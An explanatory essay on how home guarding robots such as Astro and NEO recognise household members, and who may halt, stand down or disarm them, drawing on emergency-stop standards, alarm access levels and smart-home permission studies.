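# How home guarding robots should recognise household members and stand down on command

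## What a home guarding robot does and the errors it can make

A home guarding robot is a mobile robot that patrols a house and responds to people it classifies as intruders. Unlike a burglar alarm, which makes a noise when it senses a door opening, the robot goes towards the person, so it needs a way to tell household members from other people. Its response may be as mild as sending a picture to the owner's phone, but a heavier robot could stand in the doorway.

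Someone has to set the robot up before it can guard a home. An *enrolled person* is anyone whose voice, face or device the owner has registered with the robot. An *operator* is an enrolled person whose commands the robot obeys. A household may enrol a child so that the child doesn't set off the alarm, without giving the child authority to switch the robot off.

### The guarding cycle

The best-documented example is Astro, a wheeled robot with a screen and a telescoping camera. *Guard Bot*, a 2021 news item, reports that Amazon unveiled it that year at an introductory price of $999. Astro guards a home in five steps: it detects a person, identifies them, classifies them, responds, and ends the response.

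Detection can start from a sound, such as breaking glass, or from the camera. Amazon Science describes a neural network that finds a face in the picture before a recognition stage tries to identify it. Errors can occur before the robot tries to identify anyone. Google's *Troubleshoot familiar face detection*, a help page for its Nest home cameras, warns that a camera may mistake a person crawling on the ground for a pet. A guarding robot with that fault could ignore a crawling burglar.

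To identify people, Astro turns images of each enrolled face into a set of numbers, which Amazon calls a visual ID, and updates those numbers over time. When somebody comes into view, the robot tries to match that person to one of its stored visual IDs. All of this happens on the device, and up to ten members of a household can enrol.

Classification determines what a failed match means, and Astro does this crudely. It classes a person as either recognised or unrecognised, and its response depends on the mode the owner has chosen. Astro can report an unrecognised person in the Away and Home modes, but doesn't look for one in the Disarmed mode. These categories and modes don't distinguish a burglar from a plumber. Astro leaves that judgement to a human, who gets a phone alert and can open a live video view.

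What the robot does next depends on whether the owner has a subscription. Without one, Astro stays where it is while monitoring. With one, it can patrol, film each room, go to the source of a noise and follow an unrecognised person around the house. The owner can also talk through it from the phone. In 2022 Amazon connected Astro to remote professional guards in a service for small businesses, such as shops and offices. If the alarm went off, the robot drove to the spot, and the guards watched through its cameras and could call for help or warn the intruder off by voice. Amazon later ended the service. *Information About Astro Secure*, a notice from Amazon's home-security company, Ring, gave subscribers until 25 September 2024 to use their patrol features and said the household model was still supported.

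The last step, ending the response, gets the least attention. The robot might stop responding because the person leaves, because the person turns out to belong there, or because somebody orders it to stop. Amazon's FAQ lists a command that stops Astro moving and a mode that switches monitoring off, but no command for "this person is fine, keep watching for others". An owner with a plumber in the house can ignore the alerts or turn monitoring off.

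It is hard to tell from outside how well Astro did any of this. *Guard Bot* reports that developers told Vice, which published leaked documents about the project, that the robot was fragile, tended to fall down stairs and often misidentified people. This is weak evidence about the finished product, because it is secondhand and concerns a machine that was not yet on sale. Biometric Update, writing a year later about the same leak, thought it unrealistic that an Astro would scare a burglar out of a house. That seems right for a small machine with no arms, whose only real deterrent is that someone may be watching remotely.

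### What is on sale in late 2026

Astro never became a mass product. Digital Trends' *What's going on with Amazon Astro in 2024?* found that Amazon was still selling it by invitation only, three years after the launch. The robots people can now buy or order differ considerably in what they can physically do, and these differences matter more for safety than how the robots are marketed.

The cheaper home guarding robots are cameras on wheels, which can watch, talk and get in people's way. CyberGuy's *How this robot helps you protect and connect your home* describes the EBO X, from the Chinese family robot maker Enabot, as patrolling with face recognition and two-way audio. Enabot announced a smaller EBO Mini at $169.99 in May 2026, according to BriefGlance's *Enabot's New Robot Companions Roll Beyond Simple Home Security* (2026), which relays the company's own claims.

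Robot dogs are a bulkier type of home guarding robot. TechNode (2025) reported the launch of Dobot's Rover X1, a household robot with wheeled legs, at RMB 7,499 (about $1,030). Dobot lists home security patrol, filming and coding lessons among its uses, and the robot can carry household items over grass and slopes. It could plausibly block a corridor, though the announcement doesn't describe it doing so on purpose. Another Chinese firm, Vbot, expected to sell its SuperDog in North America, Europe and the Middle East from the second quarter of 2026, according to a press release carried by Fortune (2026). Professional robot dogs cost far more, with the Spot robots that patrol data centres priced from $175,000 to $300,000 (Fortune, 2026).

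Some home robots are humanoids with hands. The one closest to ordinary homes is NEO, from the American-Norwegian company 1X. It is 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg, has a soft body in a knitted suit, and is already being built at a factory in California, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes tendon-driven hands with touch sensing and force control. NEO costs $20,000, and 1X says that deliveries in the United States start in 2026. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* describes this as a company plan.

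1X sells its humanoid robot NEO for laundry and tidying, not for guarding, and it can still do little on its own. In an early press trial, even with a human steering it through a VR headset, it took more than a minute to fetch a bottle from the fridge and nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. Figure, a rival humanoid maker, did better in its own tests in September 2026, when its robots completed 56% of household tasks in 30 homes that were new to them. That is good progress, but the success rate is too low to justify letting a robot grab a burglar.

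None of these products sold for security can do much to a person. Only one product has capable hands, and it is sold for other uses. That may soon change. Fortune's *Amazon buys Fauna Robotics, maker of the Sprout humanoid robot* (2026) reported that Amazon, which makes Astro, bought the humanoid company in March 2026, although a robot that dances and picks up toys is still some way from being a security guard.

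### Halt, stand-down, disarm and restart

People who say "stop" or "turn it off" may mean different things. In a *halt*, the robot stops moving and applies no force, though it may still watch, record and call for help. A *stand-down* ends its response to one person and returns it to ordinary watching. A *disarm* switches off the whole guarding function, including detection, recording and alarms. A *restart* sets the robot moving again after a halt, or puts it back on guard after a disarm. These commands should require different levels of permission because they would do different amounts of damage if the wrong person gave them.

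A mistaken halt does fairly little harm. The camera keeps running and the robot can still call for help, although it can no longer follow a burglar upstairs. Astro halts when someone says "Astro, stop", and Amazon's FAQ lists no requirement for a code or voice match. An *emergency stop*, such as the red button on factory machines, is a stronger form of halt. A person triggers it with one deliberate action, and it overrides every other function and stays in effect until someone resets it by hand.

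A mistaken disarm leaves the house unguarded, so alarm makers put more checks on disarming by voice than on arming. Astro accepts a spoken disarm only if the owner has turned that feature on in the app, and Amazon says the robot also asks for a voice code if the owner has set one. Amazon mentions no code for putting Astro on watch with the words "Astro, I'm leaving". Amazon's instructions to other alarm makers are stricter about disarming, and have users set up a code when they opt in to doing it by voice. The help page *Alarm.com Skill Interact with your security system through Amazon Alexa*, from a separate alarm company, gives sample phrases in which arming needs no PIN and disarming needs a four-digit one.

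By convention, anyone may make the house more guarded, but only someone with a secret may make it less so. This works well for a siren on a wall, because arming it hurts nobody. It works much less well for a robot that follows people around. Someone who has just halted a robot because it frightened them has good reason to care who can restart it, because that may be the person they are afraid of.

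Stand-down commands are harder to classify because the robot has to identify both the speaker and the person the speaker is vouching for, perhaps in a dark hallway while both are talking. A mistake can let an intruder move freely through the house while the robot continues to guard it against everyone else.

Some real controls stop the robot's movement and turn off its sensors together. Amazon explains that pressing Astro's microphones/cameras off button once leaves the robot unable to move or respond to its wake word, and pressing it again restores both. This is a good privacy control because, according to the FAQ, the button disconnects power to the cameras, microphones and navigation sensors. On a guard robot, a frightened guest can use the button to stop the robot, but a burglar within arm's reach can also use it to keep the robot from seeing him, and anyone can undo the guest's stop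 by pressing the button again.

### False accepts and false rejects

When a robot's permissions depend on identity, a recognition error can give authority to the wrong person or deny it to someone entitled to it. A *false accept* happens when the robot takes a stranger for an enrolled person. A *false reject* happens when it fails to recognise someone who is enrolled. A recogniser usually scores how closely a face or voice resembles the stored one and accepts it if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false accepts but increases false rejects. Better cameras and software can reduce both, but for a given system the maker has to choose how many of one to accept in order to reduce the other.

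When a guarding robot makes a false accept, it lets a burglar past without sending an alert. If the same recogniser also decides whose orders count, the burglar can disarm the robot as well. A *spoof* is a deliberate attempt to cause a false accept with a photograph, a mask, a recording or a cloned voice. False accepts can also happen without a spoof. Google says that its cameras have trouble distinguishing between close relatives, which is a problem if the person a family wants to keep out is a relative, such as a brother.

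The risk of mistaking a stranger for a household member also grows with the number of people enrolled. If a stranger has a chance *p* of matching each stored face, and the matches are independent, the chance of matching at least one of *n* faces is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.1% and ten people enrolled, the chance is just under 1%.

A false reject sends the robot after someone who lives there, and may also make it ignore an operator's orders. When Astro fails to recognise a face, Amazon suggests checking that the person is at the ideal distance of 5 to 10 feet and that no more than one face is in view. Two people struggling in a hallway would meet neither condition.

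False rejects are probably also the more common error, because a home robot mostly sees the people who live with it. Suppose it sees family members 50 times a day and fails to recognise them 1% of the time. It would then raise a false alarm every two days, or roughly 1,800 in ten years, and a burglar may never come in that time. These figures are illustrative, and measured error rates depend heavily on camera, distance and light. But under most reasonable assumptions, nearly everyone the robot stops will have a right to be there. A false alarm is an annoyance if the robot only films, but a 30 kg robot with hands could injure a resident.

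### One household, three hard cases

A household might have two adults, both operators, and a child who is enrolled but isn't an operator. A cleaner who has never enrolled comes once a week, and one night there may be an intruder. A person the robot doesn't recognise isn't necessarily an intruder. The cleaner has a key and a right to be in the kitchen, yet a robot like Astro in Away mode could follow her from room to room.

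In the first hard case, a guest who is also not enrolled meets the robot while walking to the bathroom at night, panics and shouts "stop". Almost everyone would want the robot to stop.

In the second case, an intruder shouts "stop". The robot has the same evidence as it had with the guest: an unknown face and an unknown voice saying the same word in the same frightened tone. If it obeys the guest on that evidence, it will obey the intruder too. Separating the command to halt from the command to stand down helps a good deal, because the robot can halt for both people but keep filming and calling for help. The intruder can still stop it from moving, though.

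In the third case, one adult in the household uses the robot against the other, or stands it down in order to attack them. Even perfect recognition may not prevent this, because the robot has correctly identified the person giving the orders. Existing products already have features that could be misused in this way. SMARTmania reports that NEO's owner can drive it from anywhere in the world with a phone app and a VR headset. When somebody starts a live view on Astro, people nearby can normally cancel it, but not in Away mode, according to Amazon's FAQ. One adult could therefore remove that option by setting Away mode while the other is at home.

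Four views compete over who may command such a robot and how far:

- Anyone must be able to stop the robot, because the person it is hurting may well be someone it doesn't recognise.
- Only a recognised person may stand the guard down, because a guard that any burglar can dismiss protects nobody.
- The owner's authority must have limits, because the operator may be the one doing the harm.
- Home guarding robots should never use force, because a household can live with the mistakes of a machine that only watches, warns and reports.

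## The view that anyone must be able to stop the robot

Engineers design industrial machinery on the principle that anyone who is in danger from a machine, or sees someone else in danger, should be able to stop it at once. A home guarding robot that follows this principle halts for the owner, the cleaner, a visiting child and a burglar. The principle covers only halting, so someone who holds this view can still want the robot to require a code or a face match before it stands down or disarms.

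The case for letting anyone stop the robot comes from accidents. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant, climbed over a safety fence to repair a robotic arm, and the arm crushed him. According to Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026), opening the fence would have cut the robot's power, but his colleagues didn't know that and had to watch until somebody managed to switch it off. Not knowing how to stop a robot isn't quite the same problem as having a robot that ignores strangers, but either can leave bystanders unable to help. A guest in a private house will usually know even less about the robot than Urada's colleagues did.

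Other accidents show that a stop control can do little by itself. In 1979 a one-ton transfer vehicle at a Ford plant in Michigan struck Robert Williams from behind and killed him instantly. A stop button would not have saved him, and half an hour passed before anyone found his body. In 1984 an American worker who had taken a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier crossed a safety rail to clear up scrap metal. The back end of a robot crushed him in a spot he apparently thought was safe. Safety engineers therefore treat the emergency stop as a last resort for when other protections have failed.

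### What an emergency stop has to do

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets the main rules for emergency stops in ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015). The rules apply to all machines except hand-held or hand-operated ones and those where an emergency stop wouldn't reduce the risk.

A person must be able to trigger the stop with a single action. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists the usual forms: a palm button, a wire, rope or bar, a handle, or a foot pedal without a cover. ISO defines the device as manually actuated, so a spoken "stop" doesn't meet the definition. A home robot could also respond to voice commands, but it would still need something to press or pull.

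The stop must also work at all times and override every other function in every operating mode. On a guarding robot, that would include patrolling, following someone and blocking a doorway. ISO adds that the stop must not impair other protective functions, such as releasing trapped people or suppressing fires. Calling for help is arguably another such function. If so, the robot's phone link and perhaps its camera should keep running after the stop, which rules out a button like Astro's that also switches off the sensors.

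Once someone stops the robot, no start command can work until someone resets the stop. Engineers call this latching. If a guest stops a robot in a hallway, the owner can't restart it from a phone across town. Resetting the stop must not start the robot either. It only makes a restart possible, so getting the robot moving again takes two deliberate steps.

ISO classes the emergency stop as a complementary measure and forbids designers to use it in place of other safeguards. A maker would have to limit the force and speed of a robot that could grip people dangerously hard, even if it had an emergency stop button. Stopping must not create new hazards, and whether the robot should cut its power immediately or brake first depends on the machine.

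The ISO rule most relevant to a guarding robot is that nobody should have to think about the consequences before pressing the stop button. Suppose a neighbour with a spare key comes in and finds the robot pinning a man to the floor. The man might be a burglar or the owner's brother-in-law. Under this rule, the neighbour shouldn't have to work out which before stopping the robot.

None of these general requirements mentions who may press the button. ISO (1996) illustrated an earlier edition with a timeline that begins when "a person" realises that an emergency stop is necessary. "Anyone" is therefore an inference from the rules, but it is hard to see how a maker could follow them and still prevent some people from stopping the robot.

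### Why an identity check gets in the way

A maker might want only people the robot recognises to be able to stop it. If the check involves a code, it breaks the single-action rule, because the person has to press the button and then remember four digits. A face check avoids this problem because the camera can check the person's face while they press the button.

But a face check makes the stop depend on the recogniser, and the recogniser may be what caused the emergency. Suppose a robot fails to recognise residents in 1% of encounters. Its maker might claim that the stop works for residents 99% of the time. A resident is most likely to need the stop, however, when the robot has just mistaken them for an intruder. The light, the angle and the hood over the resident's face are probably still the same a few seconds later. If the recogniser repeats its error nine times out of ten, then

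P(stop refused, given that the robot has mistaken a resident for an intruder) = 0.9

even though the overall failure rate is 0.01. The numbers are invented, but the dependence between the two failures is realistic. Engineers call it a common-cause failure, because one fault disables both the normal behaviour and the protection against it. For people the owner never enrolled, such as the cleaner or a paramedic, a working face check would refuse the stop nearly every time.

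A check would also add a weak part to a simple mechanism. ISO counts the whole chain that carries out the stop, from input through processing to output, as safety-related equipment, so a face recogniser placed between the button and the motors would have to be as dependable as the rest of the chain. A neural network that needs decent light and a clear view of one face would struggle to meet the high standard of reliability that a button and switch can meet.

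The conflict is much weaker for restarting. ISO requires a deliberate human act to reset the stop, but the general requirements don't specify who must perform it. A maker could let anyone halt the robot and still require a code before it moves again. People who want to restrict who can stand the guard down can use that gap.

A stop that anyone can use also has to be within reach. Mint's *All alone with a robot*, an opinion column, asks where the physical off switch on a home robot is, as distinct from an app or a voice command that the robot may not obey. The column describes a humanoid at the World Robot Conference 2026 in Beijing that lost its remote connection during a demonstration, fell on its back and thrashed about. Staff had to pin it down to switch it off. This is a single anecdote, but it shows that a person may have to grapple with a moving machine to reach a button on its body.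 A portable stop button on a keyring would help residents, and ISO 13850 has a section on portable control stations, but a guest wouldn't be carrying one. For guests, the robot probably needs a large button that someone on the floor can reach, with a spoken halt as a second way to stop it.

Interest in this view is growing among people who write standards for humanoids. A study group at the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, recommended making all humanoid behaviour transparent and interruptible, according to Rocking Robots' *IEEE report calls for new standards to safely integrate humanoid robots*. The word "interruptible" doesn't specify who may interrupt the robot, which is the disputed question for guarding robots.

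### The rules being written for home robots

ISO 13850 covers machines in general, while ISO 13482 deals specifically with personal care robots. The current revision of ISO 13482 is meant to replace the 2014 edition, *Robots and robotic devices*. Well before household humanoids went on sale, *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* (Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard, 2021) identified gaps in that edition and called for a new standard for robots that move among the public.

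The revision is broader. ISO's *Robotics* (2024), the draft that national standards bodies voted on between August and November 2024, covers service robots in both personal and professional use. It excludes toys, flying robots, anything faster than 20 km/h and "military or public force application robots". The last exclusion does not seem to cover a privately owned guarding robot, because "public force" most naturally means the police and similar state services. The draft also applies to a robot with several intended uses if at least one of them is in scope, so a humanoid that both tidies and guards a home would probably be covered because it tidies.

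The draft of ISO 13482 lists ISO 13850 among the documents indispensable for applying it, so the emergency-stop rules in ISO 13850 also apply to service robots. But ISO 13482 covers a particular kind of machine, and such a standard takes precedence where it departs from a general one, so the committee could in principle write a different stop rule for service robots.

The draft's contents list covers much of a guarding robot's behaviour. It has a clause on stopping, with parts on stopping functions and braking, and another on start and restart interlocks, which prevent a machine from moving until certain conditions hold. A further clause covers autonomous decisions and actions. Under user interfaces, the draft covers robots with several command devices, as when two adults each have the app, and protection against unauthorised use. A new clause on cyber security includes the management of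 access privileges.

The draft therefore covers both stopping, which has its own clause, and protection against unauthorised use, which comes under the design of the user interface. This layout would suit a robot that strangers can stop but can't command. We can't infer much more from it, because the public preview ends partway through the definitions and the requirements are in a document that ISO sells. The heading alone doesn't show whether the clause on unauthorised use would support a maker who wanted to put a face check on the stop button.

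In June 2026, the status page for ISO's *Robotics* still listed the revision as a final draft in the approval phase, and its publication was unconfirmed in early October 2026.

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute in South Korea, thinks the revision will fall short even once it is published. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), he argues that a home robot's safety depends on both the machine and the people around it, because the robot changes what people do, and their behaviour changes what it perceives and does next. ISO 13482 acknowledges some of the resulting hazards, including unpredictable behaviour and wrong autonomous decisions, but according to Lee it has no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for them. He adds that older people, often the intended users, have no systematic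 representation in the groups writing the standard, so the committee implicitly decides whose way of moving counts as normal.

The ISO committee doesn't appear to have replied in public, but the broad complaint in the interview's introduction, that the revision proposes no tests at all, goes too far. The draft has a section on verification and validation under its clause on autonomous decisions, a mandatory annex on how well safety functions must perform, and an example of how to evaluate braking distance. Humanoid Intel's *Humanoid robot safety*, a trade site's overview, also lists a separate 2020 ISO technical report with test methods for personal care robots. Governments are responsible for enforcement, since ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

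Lee's narrower point still holds. It is easy to measure how far a robot travels after somebody presses the button, but harder to test whether a frightened guest who has never seen the robot can find the button in the dark, or whether a person with a tremor can press it. Those harder questions matter most if anyone must be able to stop the robot, and, as Lee says, they concern the person and the robot together. A useful test, which Urada's colleagues would have failed, would put untrained people of different ages in a dim corridor with a moving robot and record how many stop it within, say, three seconds.

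In January 2026 the British standards body BSI published a second relevant draft, *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use* (2026). It is a draft safety standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes the rules for electrical appliances. Its title fits home guarding robots better than any in the ISO list. BSI's public entry gives only the title, date and committee, so it doesn't show whether the draft would let everyone stop the robot.

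An emergency stop also needs somebody able to press it. If the only person in the room is unconscious or pinned face down, the robot has to detect that something is wrong and reach a safe state by itself. A fail-safe design covers part of this, because it puts the robot into a safe state after a fault or a lost signal without anyone's help. The standard IEEE 7009-2024 (IEEE, 2024) offers methods and tools for building fail-safe mechanisms into autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. Wallace, in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, describes it as a freely available framework of requirements. He chairs the working group but writes in a personal capacity, and says the group is already developing an extension. Because the standard covers autonomous systems in general, a maker would still have to work out what "safe" means for a robot that is protecting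 a household from a burglar.

Among these texts, only the EU Machinery Regulation has the force of law. It will replace the Machinery Directive in January 2027, and Humanoid Intel reports that it brings a new conformity assessment for robots with AI-based safety functions. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* explains that manufacturers must assess risks over the machine's whole life, including how they intend it to evolve and how autonomous it will be. The paper describes this as a minimum level of safety that falls well short of regulating robots fully. The rule on AI-based safety functions could matter a good deal for an identity check on the stop button, because a face recogniser that decides whether a stop takes effect looks like such a function. A maker who left out the recogniser would have one less safety function to put through the assessment.

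ISO's committee prepared the draft revision in response to a request from the European Commission, and an annex sets out how its clauses relate to the new Regulation's essential requirements. If the EU formally adopts the finished standard for this purpose, a maker who follows it can presume that the robot meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The wording on stopping and on unauthorised use would then carry far more weight than that of a voluntary standard normally does.

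Researchers have done fairly little to check whether any of these rules suit a home. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 peer-reviewed studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and handling falls, while fewer looked at standards, cyber security or social questions. The argument for letting anyone stop the robot therefore relies mainly on experience with industrial machines.

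### The burglar can press it too

The obvious objection is that an intruder can press the button as easily as a guest. Factories mostly avoid this problem because nearly everyone who can reach an emergency stop there is allowed in the building, and few gain anything by pressing it without cause. ISO's *Robotics*, a separate working draft from April 2026 on requirements common to industrial and service robots, describes an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts its access. A guarding robot exists because somebody may come in without permission, and that person gains a lot by stopping it. The factory rule may also be right for homes, but its success in factories is weaker evidence for this than it first appears.

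Latching makes the problem worse because it protects a burglar in the same way that it protects a guest from an angry owner. Once the burglar has pressed the button, the owner can't restart the robot from the bedroom and has to go downstairs, where the burglar is, to reset it.

ISO 13850 makes an exception for machines where an emergency stop wouldn't reduce the risk, but this doesn't cover a guarding robot strong enough to hurt someone. ISO ties emergency situations to the machine's operation or malfunction, so the relevant risk is the one the robot poses to people near it, and a stop reduces that risk. A manufacturer might argue that stopping the robot increases the danger to the family by freeing the intruder, but that isn't the risk the exception refers to.

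The main answer to the objection is that an emergency stop is there to protect whoever the machine is hurting. A robot crushing a burglar's chest is as much an emergency as one crushing a guest's. ISO defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and makes no exception for people who shouldn't be there. An exception would also be risky in practice, because the robot would have to decide correctly, in the middle of a struggle, that the person under it is an intruder. A mistake could kill a member of the family.

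That answer is convincing when the robot is using force, but weaker when the robot is only in the way. If a robot is standing in front of a child's bedroom door and touching nobody, no one needs rescuing from it, and a stranger who presses the button removes the only thing between them and the child. A supporter of the open stop can reply that the robot can't reliably tell this stranger from a grandparent checking on the child, and that a halted robot still fills part of the doorway and can still call for help. Both points are fair, but a supporter who makes them concedes that a robot anyone can halt won't hold back a determined intruder for long.

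## The view that only a recognised person may stand the guard down

The security case for checking identity is that if a robot stands down for anyone who says the right phrase, a burglar only has to learn the phrase, which is probably in the manual. *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)* (He, Golla and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example, in which a burglar asks a smart speaker through a slightly open window to unlock the front door.

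On this view, the robot should stand down or disarm only after recognising the speaker as an operator. The strictest version also requires this check before the robot halts, so it would keep following a stranger who shouted "stop". Only this version conflicts with the emergency-stop rules.

### How burglar alarms handle the same problem

European alarm standards divide users into four access levels. Anyone can use level 1 without a code. Householders have level 2, which lets them disarm the system and reset it after an alarm, and the installer's engineers have level 3. Even the engineers normally need a householder's permission to access the system, according to NSI's *Guidance on the implementation of BS EN 50131-1:2006 +A1:2009* (2010), a bulletin from a British body that approves alarm companies. On all but the highest of the four security grades, an engineer standing at the panel while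 the alarm is off doesn't need permission, but a sounder must announce the access, and on grades 2 and 3 the system must also send a notice off the premises. A robot maker could require its own support staff to get permission too, so that nobody at the company could drive the robot without a resident's consent.

These rules give householders a lot of power. In a trade article from about 2003, Kane and Tate explained that the owner has complete authority over the system and can delegate it. NSI notes that since the 2009 edition, any level 2 user may also add or delete other level 2 users and their codes. This saves a call to the installer, but it lets one adult in a house delete the other's code.

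The standards set a minimum number of possible variations for a code: 1,000 on a grade 1 system, 10,000 on grade 2 and a million on grade 4. A four-digit PIN meets the grade 2 minimum, and a random guess at one succeeds 0.01% of the time. An installer may use fingerprints or iris scans instead, but NSI says they must be equivalent to the same number of variations. If a robot's face recogniser accepted 5% of strangers, a stranger would be 500 times more likely to get past it than to guess a four-digit PIN in one try, and the recogniser would fall well short of grade 1 too.

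A burglar can also keep guessing. *Alarm systems* (2003), an early control-panel specification from CENELEC, Europe's electrical standards body, included tests for whether the panel ignores further input or raises a tamper signal after repeated wrong codes. The 2025 draft of the current edition, which CENELEC published in February 2026, still lists a test for invalid attempts. A lockout works well for disarming but would be dangerous for halting, because a terrified guest who shouted "stop" several times could trigger the lockout and be unable to stop the robot.

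Alarms also give residents time to prove who they are. According to Kane and Tate, residents have at most 45 seconds to finish disarming the system before the alarm must go off. If a resident wanders into the wrong room on the way to the keypad and trips a detector, NSI explains that the system must warn people inside for at least 30 seconds, and the entry time must run out, before it notifies anyone outside. The 30-second minimum still appears in the timing diagrams of BSI's *BS 8243:2021* (2021). A robot could copy this by keeping its distance from an unrecognised person, asking for a code, and calling for outside help only after the delay. It would have to avoid using force during the delay, or the delay would not help a resident it had failed to recognise.

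The delay matters because repeated false alarms can lose a household its police response. Under the UK's National Police Chiefs' Council policy, as NSI summarises it, police withdraw their response after three false calls from an intruder alarm in twelve months. A robot that wrongly challenged a resident every two days, as in the earlier illustration, and called the police each time would make three false calls within a week.

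Alarm practice is good evidence for putting strong checks on disarming. *Alarm systems* (2009), an amendment to the European system standard, defines "unset" as a state in which the system can't notify anyone of an intruder, so disarming is among the most serious commands a guard can receive. Alarm practice is much weaker evidence for putting checks on halting, because a halted robot can still raise the alarm and a wall panel, which never moves, has no equivalent command. A robot that wrongly rejects a resident's command to halt might be on top of them, which is more dangerous than the siren they would have to put up with if a panel wrongly rejected them.

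### What people want in a shared home

Alarm panels mostly treat a household as a few people who know the code. To study finer distinctions, He and colleagues asked 425 people in the United States about one smart-home capability each, from a set of 22 that included switching a camera off. Participants said whether a spouse, a teenager, a young child, a visiting relative, a babysitter and a neighbour should have that capability always, sometimes or never.

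He and colleagues' main finding was that people want to give permission for particular actions rather than whole devices. Participants were fairly relaxed about who answered the door through a smart lock, but about 77% would never let others delete the same lock's log. Averaged over all capabilities, 93.5% would always give access to a spouse, compared with 10.3% for a babysitter and 0.7% for a neighbour. The researchers suggested default rules in which visitors can adjust the lights while they are in the house but can't operate locks, doors or cameras, and nobody can delete logs.

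The researchers also asked what would happen if the system wrongly gave or refused permission. Everyone who would never let a neighbour switch a security camera on or off said that wrongly allowing it would be a major inconvenience. Wrongful refusals bothered people too, especially with locks, and some worried that a spouse who was refused would feel distrusted.

These answers support restricting who can disarm a guarding robot, since disarming it is a lot like switching off the cameras. They provide little evidence about who should be able to halt it, because the closest capability in the study was switching a lawn mower on or off remotely, and the survey asked householders about their own inconvenience, not visitors about their safety. Only about 19 people answered questions about each capability, and most of the situations were hypothetical.

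A robot maker could easily make permissions too fine-grained. Zeng and Roesner (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, found that smart-home products sometimes lacked even basic access control for several users, so they built a prototype app that provided it. Most people who tried the app at home stopped using the controls and relied on trust instead, according to Malkin, Luo and colleagues' summary in *Optimistic Access Control for the Smart Home*. A family probably won't maintain a long list of rules for its robot either, so the factory settings matter a great deal.

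Malkin and colleagues tested a looser approach, which they call optimistic access control. Anyone physically in the home can start using a device without permission, for instance by scanning a code on it, and existing users are notified and can revoke the access. In surveys of 604 people, only around 20% preferred this to existing methods, though almost 40% did for some uses, such as looking at data from cameras and locks. Malkin and colleagues say it fails with one-time visitors and in abusive relationships, because the person misusing the device may not care who finds out.

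A burglar is a one-time visitor of this kind, which rules out optimistic access for disarming the robot. Optimistic access is better suited to halting it, because the notification would wake the family even though it wouldn't deter the burglar.

### Security robots turned against their owners

Borenstein and Miller (2013) warned in *Robots and the Internet* that a security robot might open the door for a burglar or turn against the rightful owners of the house. They thought this was "not far-fetched", particularly if such robots came to accept new orders over the internet. An outsider can break into the network connection that carries orders from the owner or manufacturer. Automatic software updates might also change how the robot behaves without anyone noticing.

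This strengthens the case for checking who gives an order, but it also shows that recognising faces isn't enough, because an attacker can send commands through the manufacturer's server without appearing on camera. Remote commands therefore need their own proof of identity, at least as strong as that required from people in the room.

Borenstein and Miller wanted designers to ask whether each robot needs an internet connection. They drew on the work of Charles Perrow, who studied industrial accidents and advised keeping the parts of a system separate so that a failure in one doesn't spread to the rest. A guarding robot needs some connection to call for help, but its maker could let it send alerts out and accept movement commands only from inside the house. An owner on holiday could then not send the robot to investigate a noise, and being able to do that is one of the main reasons to buy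 one.

The article argues from plausible scenarios and doesn't report an attack on a real guarding robot. Little research seems to have been done since then. *Comprehensive Guide to Home Robot Security* (Hashemi and Hung, 2025) still describes earlier work on the security of home robots as limited, and draws on lessons from smart homes and other networked machines.

### When a check on stopping is worth it

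In the strict version of this view, the robot obeys "stop" only from people it recognises. To test this, suppose that of 100 stop calls, 89 come from enrolled people, 10 from people who are allowed to be there but aren't enrolled, such as guests and cleaners, and 1 from an intruder. Suppose also that the false accept and false reject rates are both 5%.

The check blocks 95% of intruder calls (0.95 of a call). It also blocks 5% of calls from enrolled people (4.45 calls) and 95% of calls from legitimate people who aren't enrolled (9.5 calls), or 13.95 legitimate calls in total. That is about 14.7 legitimate calls blocked for every intruder call blocked, so the check is worth having only if wrongly obeying a stop does at least about 15 times as much harm as wrongly refusing one.

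More generally, let *E*, *G* and *I* be the numbers of calls from enrolled people, from legitimate people who aren't enrolled, and from intruders. Let *r* be the false reject rate and *a* the false accept rate. The break-even ratio is

(*Er* + *G*(1 − *a*)) / (*I*(1 − *a*)) = *Er* / (*I*(1 − *a*)) + *G* / *I*

The ratio moves a lot when the assumptions change:

| Assumption changed | Legitimate calls blocked | Intruder calls blocked | Break-even ratio |
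|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.95 | 0.95 | 15 |
| Recognition makes no errors | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| False rejects rise to 30%, as they might in a dark hallway | 36.2 | 0.95 | 38 |
| The intruder has a spoof that works half the time | 13.95 | 0.5 | 28 |
| Everyone except the intruder is enrolled | 4.95 | 0.95 | 5 |
| 10 calls in 100 come from intruders, 80 from enrolled people and 10 from others | 13.5 | 9.5 | 1.4 |
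| 1 call in 1,000 comes from an intruder, 899 from enrolled people and 100 from others | 139.95 | 0.95 | 147 |

Even a perfect recogniser would lower the ratio only from 15 to 10, because it would still refuse every guest. The *G* / *I* part of the formula doesn't depend on the error rates, and a household can reduce it only by enrolling its visitors.

The share of calls that come from intruders matters far more, but nobody knows what it is, and it may change. If burglars learn that a popular robot halts for anyone, they will say "stop" every time they meet one and might even prefer houses that have it. This possibility is the best argument for the strict version. If intruders made 10 of every 100 calls, the check would be worth having even if wrongly obeying a stop were only slightly worse than wrongly refusing one.

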